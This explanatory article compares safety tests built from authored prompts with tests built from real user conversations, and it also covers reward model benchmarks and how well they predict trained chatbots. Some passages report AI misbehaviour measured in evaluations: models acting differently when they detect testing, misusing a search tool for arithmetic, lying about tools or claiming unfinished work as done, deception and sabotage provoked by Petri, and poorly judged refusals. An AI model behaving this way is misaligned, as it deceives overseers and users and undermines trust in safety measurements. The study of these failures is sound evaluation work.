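OpenAI has published some of the most direct comparisons between the two kinds of test in the safety and performance reports it releases with new models. Its standard test for disallowed content uses fairly straightforward requests, presumably written for the test, for things such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. An LLM judge checks each response, and the score is the share of responses it does not find unsafe. By 2025, new models were getting nearly perfect scores.

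OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a second test, Production Benchmarks, with conversations meant to represent what people send to its products. These conversations are harder than those in the standard test and usually have several turns. ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use other tools, scored between 98.8% and 100% in every category of the standard test. On Production Benchmarks, its scores ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as level with the earlier model o3 on the standard test, but it beat o3 in all 11 categories of Production Benchmarks.

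A few weeks later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave both sets of scores for the same four models. The table shows the simple average across categories.

| Model | Standard test (8 categories) | Production Benchmarks (11 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 84.8% |

The largest gpt-oss model ranks first on both tests, but the order of the other three models reverses from one test to the other. The standard test doesn't show how differently the models behave in harder conversations. For example, all four scored 100% on the standard test's requests for help with violent crimes, but in the corresponding category of Production Benchmarks, o4-mini scored 84.5% and GPT-4o scored 63.3%.

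The reversal is less impressive than it looks, because only 1.4 points separate the best and worst averages on the standard test, and a few responses could change the order. The two tests also use different categories, so their averages cover slightly different behavior.

The choice of conversations may also have favored the newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. In mid-2025, those models included GPT-4o and o4-mini. If some of the conversations were chosen because these two models had handled them badly, the two would score poorly on the test even if they were no worse than the gpt-oss models in general.

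Scores on Production Benchmarks have also shifted from one report to the next. GPT-5.1 scored 83.7% on nonviolent crime in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, from March 2026, and 99.0% in the GPT-5.5 card, published the next month. GPT-5.2's score on hate fell from 97.9% in March to 92.7% in April, which moved it from ahead of GPT-5.4 to behind it, since GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% both times. OpenAI says that it retests the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations themselves vary somewhat.

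Real conversations can be difficult to grade, too. GPT-5.5 scored only 86.8% on hate, which OpenAI traced to users asking for translations of hateful text, something its policies allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still uses Production Benchmarks but warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards.

### Hard conversations and ordinary ones

Production Benchmarks come from real use, but they don't show how often a model misbehaves in real use. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% on harassment, meaning the judge found 17.8% of its responses unsafe. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's responses, or about one in 1,800, would violate the harassment policy. The benchmark rate is more than 300 times the rate in ordinary conversations, mainly because few of those conversations have anything to do with harassment.

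*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method OpenAI used to obtain the lower estimate. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response, and an LLM judge checks it for each kind of misbehavior. After the model's release, the researchers run the same checks on its real conversations to see whether the estimates were right.

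Ordinary conversations worked better than difficult ones for this purpose. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one GPT-5 model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's challenging prompts did so in 7, which is about what chance would give. The sample is small, but both sets of prompts came from users, so the comparison isolates the effect of selecting hard ones. Selecting hard prompts helped Arena-Hard reproduce a ranking of models, but it seems to be much less useful for predicting how often a failure will occur.

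The simulation was not consistently better than assuming nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its prediction was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Its worst mistake was on "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web while using the search tool to do arithmetic. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of ChatGPT's software environment rather than from changes in what people asked.

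Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that this happened far more often with traditional safety tests than with the simulated conversations, where the rate was close to that in real use. A model could therefore get a better safety score on authored prompts than its behavior with users justifies.

Even so, in one comparison the two kinds of prompt produced almost the same ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model invents long conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other serious misbehavior. The two rankings of these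 11 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs.

The agreement is surprising because the two kinds of prompt are so different. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the researchers' larger sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary lapses may reveal a general tendency that also appears in more dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious ones.

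The comparison also warrants caution because scores on both tests improved over time, and any two tests that favor newer models would produce similar rankings. The researchers took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates. Favoritism by the OpenAI judge could also have affected the ranking, although replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs.

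Rankings from WildChat matched those from OpenAI's records of real ChatGPT use less closely. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and ranked the models separately on 18 kinds of misbehavior. The average Spearman correlation with the ChatGPT rankings was 0.57. Five models from one company are harder to rank than 11 from several, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that WildChat resembles Petri more than it resembles ChatGPT.

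The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 3.6, which is fairly good for conversations that were two to three years old and failures that ranged from very rare to common. The estimates were much worse for failures that arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, such as lying about a tool or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't. For the six categories most closely tied to such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

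## Reward model accuracy on authored and on user prompts

Developers training a chatbot often choose among dozens of published reward models by their accuracy on a test made of preference pairs. The first widely used test reused mostly authored prompts. Later ones took prompts from chat logs, and one also took its labels from users' votes. A reward model that ranks first on one test can rank near the bottom of another. Most of the difference seems to come from how each test's creators decided which response was right, rather than from who wrote the prompts.

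### Pairs and lists

A reward model scores each response in a pair separately. It gets the pair right if the response labeled better (the "chosen" one) has a higher score than the other (the "rejected" one). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, write accuracy as:

accuracy = (1 / N) × Σ g(chosenᵢ, rejectedᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and g is 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses 2.1 and 2.0 in one pair, 5.0 and −3.0 in a second, and 0.4 and 0.9 in a third. It is right on the first two pairs, so its accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Both pairs count equally, even though the scores differ by only 0.1 in the first and by 8.0 in the second. Guessing would give 50% on average.

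Some tests compare the chosen response with several rejected responses instead of one. The reward model gets an item right only if it scores the chosen response above all of them. With three rejected responses, random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

### Three tests

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 pairs of responses from 23 sources, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The final score is the average of the four group scores. Frick, Li and colleagues note in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that many of the pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, whose prompts are entirely or mostly authored. Others contrast correct code with buggy code, or a refusal with a response that complies.

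Frick and colleagues then built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part, PPE Human, contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena. The researchers sampled battles so that each of 20 strong language models appeared about equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and 55% are in English. The user's vote is the label, even if the user was wrong, and ties don't count toward accuracy. The other part, PPE Correctness, uses questions from existing benchmarks, with answers that a program can check.

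*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) combines user prompts with labels based on correctness. Most of the prompts come from unreleased WildChat conversations, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | Source | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | Has no factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Users, with an added instruction | Follows the added instruction |
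| Math | 183 | Users | Reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | An existing dataset, CoCoNot | Refuses or complies as a rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | Users | Answers the question asked |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | Any of several right answers |

Users wrote 1,313 of the 1,865 prompts, or 70%, but the researchers edited some of these. One user asked for the root meaning of politics, and the researchers added a request for an emoji at the end of every sentence. For the focus domain, they had a language model write slightly different prompts and used the answers to those prompts as the rejected responses. When a user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected response described the bombings' effects on postwar international relations.

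The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts with added instructions count as much as the 495 in the focus domain.

### The case of Athene

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, compared their own reward model, which learned from users' reactions in chat logs, with eight conventional ones.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Human |
|---|---|---|
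| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 62.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8 | 64.6 |

Athene is last on RewardBench and first on PPE Human. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.26 with Athene and 0.90 without it. Eight models are too few to show how well accuracy on authored prompts predicts accuracy on users' votes.

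Evan Frick is the lead author of both PPE and the report that introduced Athene, and the two share three other authors. Researchers who work closely with Arena votes may well build a reward model that suits those votes, though the overlap doesn't show that anyone tuned Athene to the test. Athene also leads the two 70B models by only 0.4 points, and the 95% margin of error on its score would be about 0.7 points even if all 16,038 votes counted.

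Athene also does well on some tests that other researchers built. On JudgeBench, which has pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, it scored 70.1%, just behind INF-ORM's 70.2%. Its low RewardBench score is therefore more surprising than its JudgeBench score.

### Same prompts, different rankings

Zhou and colleagues built another benchmark, RMB, mainly from WildChat prompts. Fourteen language models responded to about 3,200 prompts covering 49 kinds of request, 12 of them harmful. For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo wrote five features that a good response should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. The researchers used these scores to form more than 18,000 pairs of responses, labeling the better one in each. In a sample of 200, human annotators agreed with about 75% of the labels for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness.

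Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested many reward models on seven benchmarks, including these four. Their table includes 24 older models that output a single score. For those 24, the Spearman correlations between benchmarks are:

| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.90 | | |
| RMB | 0.04 | 0.11 | |
| PPE Human | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

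The source of a benchmark's prompts does not determine how it ranks reward models. RewardBench 2 and RMB both take most of their prompts from WildChat, but their rankings are almost unrelated. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 produce almost identical rankings from different prompts.

The difference in labels is a better explanation. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mostly test whether a reward model can spot a definite fault, such as broken code, a false statement or an answer to the wrong question. In PPE Human and much of RMB, both responses may be acceptable, and the label records which one a user or GPT-4 preferred. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left pairs whose scores were far apart out of RMB.

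The correlation between PPE Human and RewardBench is sensitive to outliers, rising from 0.16 to 0.38 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Starling-RM-34B, the two models on which the benchmarks disagree most. Many of the 24 models are also closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the table contains fewer than 24 independent data points.

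Malik and colleagues report a very different result, a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between RewardBench and PPE Human across 17 reward models that they trained themselves. They made three of these models deliberately bad by training them on pairs with reversed labels. The worst scored 21.9% on RewardBench and 36.2% on PPE Human. Such models would score at the bottom of any sensible test, and without these three the correlation falls to 0.26.

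The same reward model can score differently depending on who runs the test. Frick and colleagues measured 56.6% on PPE Human for the original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, while Liu and colleagues measured 60.3%. On RMB, the same model scored 60.2% in Zhou and colleagues' test and 69.5% in Liu and colleagues'. Most of the other PPE scores match closely, so the early tests may have run this model with the wrong settings.

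### Where the 20-point drop comes from

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Both the use of real users' prompts and a change in the test's format could contribute to the drop. Each RewardBench 2 item outside the ties domain has one correct response and three wrong ones.

The corrected Skywork-Gemma model, v0.2, scores 94.3% on RewardBench. If it had the same chance of ranking the correct response above each of three wrong ones, and its errors were independent, it would rank the correct response first 83.9% of the time (0.943³). It scores 75.3% on RewardBench 2. The change from one wrong response to three could therefore account for 10.4 points of the 19-point drop, more than half.

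The same calculation for other models in Liu and colleagues' table gives a mixed picture:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with four responses | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 52.9 | 59.6 |

The two weaker models did better than the calculation predicts. One reason is that errors are not independent. A correct response with an awkward layout may score below all three wrong ones, and those three errors make the model fail one item instead of three. The calculation therefore gives close to the largest drop the format could cause.

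RMB shows how much the format matters when the prompts come from the same pool. On average, reward models and LLM judges scored 17.5 points lower on its lists than on its pairs. GPT-4o judged 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. Because each list has at least two rejected responses, GPT-4o would be expected to pass at most 66.4% of the lists if its errors were independent, and it passed 63.9%.

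The stronger models in the table lost 9 or 10 points more than expected from the format, and much of this extra loss comes from precise instructions, the RewardBench 2 domain where researchers added their own instructions to users' prompts. Skywork-Gemma scored only 37.5% in that domain, compared with 96.9% on safety, 91.7% on focus, 81.8% on ties, 76.7% on factuality and 67.2% on math. Without precise instructions, its average would be 82.9%, about one point below the expected 83.9%.

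The wrong responses are also harder to spot. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues used both ordinary mistakes by language models and subtle errors that they had told models to make. One response about the difference between Test and one-day cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The researchers discarded about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't agree on which response was accurate. Ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to catch than deliberate ones.

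The ties domain has its own scoring rule. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose the prompt is to name a color of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0. The right answers are 0.4 apart and brown is 1.6 below green, so the model passes both parts. If red got 8.0, the order would still be correct, but the spread of 3.4 would exceed the gap. Training a chatbot on those scores would then reward changing "green" to "red" more than changing "brown" to "green".

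Tuning to the first version of RewardBench may explain some of the remaining difference. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suspect that some developers had optimized for the first version. That would inflate the strongest models' scores on the first version and make their drop on the second look larger. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how many of the 20 points come from using real user prompts. Testing both sets of prompts with the same format and labeling method would answer that question.

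### Why single votes are hard to predict

The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' 2024 test, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes in PPE Human. A combination of several LLM judges matched 68.6%. Even a perfect reward model would miss many votes because people disagree, so these scores are not as poor as they look beside RewardBench scores above 90%.

Suppose a share q of users prefer the more popular of two responses. A reward model that always picks the more popular one will match a random user's vote with probability q. Two random users will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In Dubois and colleagues' study, annotators agreed 66% of the time. If every pair were equally divisive, q would be about 78%, since 0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66. A perfect reward model would then match about 78% of votes.

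The limit would be lower if people agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. If everyone agreed on a third of pairs and split evenly on the others, two users would still agree about two-thirds of the time, but no reward model could match more than two-thirds of the votes. Depending on the mixture, 66% agreement between users implies a limit between 66% and 78%, and 75% agreement implies one between 75% and 85%. Each PPE pair has only one vote, so it isn't possible to measure from this data how often Arena users would agree.

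Frick and colleagues also chose 20 popular, high-performing models, so many battles must have been close. Harder prompts made little difference, with Athene-RM-8B matching 64.4% of votes on hard prompts and 64.5% on easy ones. The judges did better on math, where the combined verdicts matched 73.6% of votes, presumably because one answer is more often plainly wrong.

Always choosing the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. When voters preferred the shorter response, the length rule was always wrong, but Nemotron matched 62.7% of the votes, the highest share of any model. Starling-RM-34B matched only 39.2% of those votes, despite a higher overall score of 62.9%. An overall accuracy of about 60% can therefore come from assessing content or from favoring longer responses.

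A reward model can rank language models well even if it predicts single votes poorly, because its errors can cancel out over thousands of votes. The original Skywork-Gemma model matched only 56.6% of votes in this test, but when Frick and colleagues used its choices to rank the 20 language models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human one. The length rule matched more votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34.

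Some disagreement reflects differences in preference rather than noise, since one user may want a short answer and another a full explanation. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes RMB and RewardBench 2 for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness in training, rather than whether a reward model reflects the preferences of different users. PPE Human doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the reward model's one fixed choice per pair with the vote of whichever user judged that pair.

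### Reward models that overrate certain chatbots

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favors the same language model. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by having five reward models score many language models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. The average scores rose with the language models' Arena scores, as they should, but a few models scored far too high for their Arena scores. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with SimPO, the method that put the small Llama model above the much larger one on AlpacaEval.

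Zhu and colleagues measure the error for a pair of language models with a "mismatch degree":

mismatch = |p̂ − p| / max(p, 1 − p)

Here p is the first model's expected win rate according to the Arena scores, and p̂ is its win rate according to the reward model. If p is 0.4 and p̂ is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. For Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 for the reward model BTRM to 0.64 for the 8B Skywork model.

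The researchers' correction, CHARM, subtracts a fixed amount from the overrated model's scores until its average win rate matches the one from the Arena. They corrected the scores for responses to 20,000 prompts, labeled the response with the higher corrected score as better, and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. As a control, they trained copies of the reward model on pairs labeled with the uncorrected scores.

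The correction helped most where the mismatch was largest. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors despite differences in style, the Skywork model's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5% overall and from 68.7% to 73.9% on chat prompts. BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch, fell slightly from 66.3% to 66.0%. On average, the five corrected models scored 0.74 points higher than the original reward models and 0.64 points higher than the control copies, so little of the gain came from the extra training alone.

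Zhu and colleagues treat the Arena score as the model's true strength, even though it comes from user prompts and the reward models were scoring responses to mostly authored ones. SimPO may have improved the small Gemma model more on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts than on what people ask in the Arena. Part of the mismatch would then reflect a real difference between the two sets of prompts, and the correction would wrongly remove it. Human votes on the same AlpacaEval responses could show whether the mismatch comes from this difference or from reward model error. Calibrating to the Arena also passes on any preference its voters have for long responses.

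Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a closely related model, somewhat higher than other reward models did. This is one reason RewardBench 2 takes its responses from 20 models.

### The newest scores

In 2025 Liu and colleagues trained eight small reward models on 26 million preference pairs from public datasets. People carefully checked some of the pairs, and language models guided by those checks labeled and filtered the rest. The best standard model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.4% on RewardBench, 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 86.4% on RMB and 77.3% on PPE Human. An experimental version, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 79.8% on PPE Human.

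That last score is slightly above the highest accuracy that 66% agreement between people would allow. Arena users may agree with each other more often than Dubois and colleagues' annotators did. The model may also have learned something specific to these votes. Liu and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark's prompts, but this wouldn't catch reworded prompts. The other six models, including one of the same size based on Qwen3, learned from the same 26 million pairs but scored between 65.3% and 70.6% on PPE Human. Scoring the models on new Arena votes, which Frick and colleagues say they can collect at any time, would show whether the lead is real.

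The 8B Llama-based model also leads Malik and colleagues' table for RewardBench 2, ahead of much larger LLM judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). Gemini scored higher on math, 89.8% to the reward model's 77.6%. Both judges date from 2025, and their successors would probably do better, especially on prompts where a judge can work out the answer itself.

Peng and colleagues' 8B reward model from February 2026 scored 86.0% on RewardBench and 62.5% on PPE Human, within the range of the eight conventional models they compared it with. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, higher than all eight. Their claim that it matches or beats conventional reward models holds against those eight on some benchmarks, but the comparison leaves out Liu and colleagues' models. Liu and colleagues' best standard model had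 already scored 86.5% on the same part of RM-Bench.

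## Which reward model scores predict the trained model

A developer can directly test whether a reward model improves a chatbot by training the chatbot with it and asking people whether they like the result, but this costs far more than running a benchmark. Frick and colleagues ran this test for nine reward models to learn which benchmark scores would have predicted the outcome.

### Nine reward models and one chatbot

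In September 2024 they picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All nine copies had the same 8,000 training prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from a set of competition math problems and 500 from a test of academic knowledge. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, 128,000 in all.

Each reward model then scored every response, and its highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one in a preference pair. To select the rejected one, the researchers drew a rank at random for each prompt and used it for every reward model. If they drew 9, each model's ninth-best response was the rejected one. The nine sets of pairs therefore differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently.

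The researchers used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each set. DPO takes fixed preference pairs and makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. The nine trained copies and three unmodified Llama models then competed only with one another on Chatbot Arena for six days, and users cast 12,190 blind votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on user votes (PPE Human) | Arena score of the trained copy |
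|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

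The best copy scored 38 points above the original model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced copies that scored slightly below the original, though each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. A developer who chose any of these four would have paid for training that brought no improvement users noticed. The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring copy, and the copy trained with InternLM2's 7B reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20B version.

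Longer or more heavily formatted responses don't explain most of the gain. With style control, the best copy scored 1209 and the original 1177, so the lead shrank only from 38 points to 32.

### What predicted the votes

Accuracy on PPE Human, the set of Arena votes, best predicted the trained copies' scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, while the overall accuracies in the table give 0.71. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers, especially in math, was also predictive, but less so. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the trained copies' scores.

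The negative correlation means that RewardBench was no help in choosing among the leading reward models of 2024, but not that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign in general. The researchers had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, where a few unusual models can reverse a correlation.

How well a reward model ranked other companies' chatbots did not predict the trained model's performance either. The Skywork-Gemma model had ranked 20 language models almost exactly as Arena users did, yet the copy of Llama trained with it did no better than the original. Errors that cancel out in a ranking still affect training, because the model learns from each misjudged pair.

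The researchers also divided the votes into six overlapping categories, including coding, math, and hard and easy prompts. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They explain that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. The difference in correlation is tiny for nine models, but nearly every measure they tried showed the same pattern.

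Nine models are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which share authors with the benchmark. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on user votes and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28.

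Most of the training prompts also came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena battles as the test, and Arena users judged the trained models. A reward model that had learned these users' preferences would score well on the test and also produce a trained model they liked. The finding is useful to a company that wants a high Arena score, but it doesn't show that accuracy on these votes predicts success with other prompts or other people.

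The training setup also limits the result. The researchers trained one small chatbot with DPO, using only responses written before training began. They caution that a method such as PPO, in which the reward model scores new responses the chatbot writes during training, may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Choosing responses and training on them

Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, tested both PPO and best-of-N sampling, and measured success with benchmarks instead of votes. In best-of-N, the chatbot writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward model score. This doesn't involve training the chatbot.

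For best-of-N, the chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which covered math, code, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its choices was 0.87, and accuracy on the factuality questions was the most useful part of the score.

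The chatbot was deliberately weak. Stronger chatbots got more of their 16 responses right, so the reward models' scores made less difference and the results were less informative. The correlation may therefore be lower for a chatbot that is already good at the task.

For PPO, RewardBench 2 trained the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with 17 reward models. Nine of these had the same base model family as the chatbot and had learned from the data that supplied the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but they all raised the chatbot's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Three deliberately bad reward models, with RewardBench 2 scores from 6.1 to 41.4, did worse, and the worst lowered the chatbot's average to 38.0.

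A developer could thus use RewardBench 2 to rule out a bad reward model, but not to pick the best of several decent ones. The other five reward models did worse than the nine, despite good benchmark scores. Each had a different base model from the chatbot or training data that differed from the PPO prompts. The table compares some of them with two of the nine.

| Base model of the reward model | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
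|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last reward model had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-N. With PPO, it raised the chatbot's average by 0.4 points, while the one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

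The published scores also allow a comparison between RewardBench 2 and two older tests, RewardBench and PPE Human. The correlations below cover 14 reward models and leave out the three deliberately bad ones.

| Test | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Human (user votes) | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

Accuracy on user votes correlates most closely with best-of-N results. This is in some ways better evidence for user votes than the Arena experiment, because the outcome is benchmark performance, which Arena users did not judge. But the 14 reward models are closely related, and their accuracies on user votes are all between 59.5% and 63.5%. The correlations with PPO are negative because the five mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results, so none of these tests would have helped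 a developer who ignored the mismatch.

### Why mismatched prompts hurt

The Skywork data and the PPO prompts came from different collections. The chatbot scored 57.0 and 58.5 with the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data, between one and four points below its scores with the matched ones. A mismatched base model lowered the score more. With the three reward models based on Llama Instruct, the chatbot scored between 54.5 and 56.4, even though all three were trained on the Tulu data.

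A reward model learns what counts as better from a limited set of prompts and responses, and its scores become less reliable as new ones differ more from that set. Suppose it learned mostly from factual questions, where the longer answer was usually more informative. If a user then asks for a shorter version of an email, the reward model may still score the longer response higher. In best-of-16, the worst outcome is picking the longest of 16 ordinary emails. PPO trains the chatbot to raise its scores, so its emails can keep getting longer until they are unlike any response the reward model learned from.

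This account fits the results, but Malik and colleagues did not test it directly. Their two datasets also don't divide neatly into authored and user prompts, so the experiment can't show how much a developer loses by using a reward model trained on authored prompts to train a chatbot on user prompts. Their advice, which applies to any mismatch, is for developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one that fits their own chatbot and data, instead of downloading the finished model.

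A second kind of mismatch arises when a benchmark's prompts differ from those the reward model will score later. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten reward models trained on the same data but with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn to simulate human preferences, then measured how well the other nine matched its rankings and how much worse a chatbot did when it used one of them instead.

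Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. In best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on math. A developer who tests a reward model on Arena-Hard's mix of subjects, more than half of it coding, would learn little about how the model handles requests very different from those.

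For PPO, testing a reward model on prompts from the same subject as the results being predicted didn't consistently help. Reward model accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with math results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during training. The wording of the test prompts mattered more for PPO than for best-of-N. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase some of the prompts, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts grew.

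They also found that test pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted PPO results. PPO trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, so the reward model increasingly has to distinguish good responses from better ones.

### The spread of the scores

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, not by how much. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. But the size of the gap matters in PPO and similar methods. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a chatbot is likely to write.

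They measure this with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the chatbot. Suppose that a chatbot writes a good response half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both have perfect accuracy on this prompt, but the second gives the chatbot very little reason to change. The minimum time that training needs for a given improvement grows in proportion to:

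variance^(−1/3)

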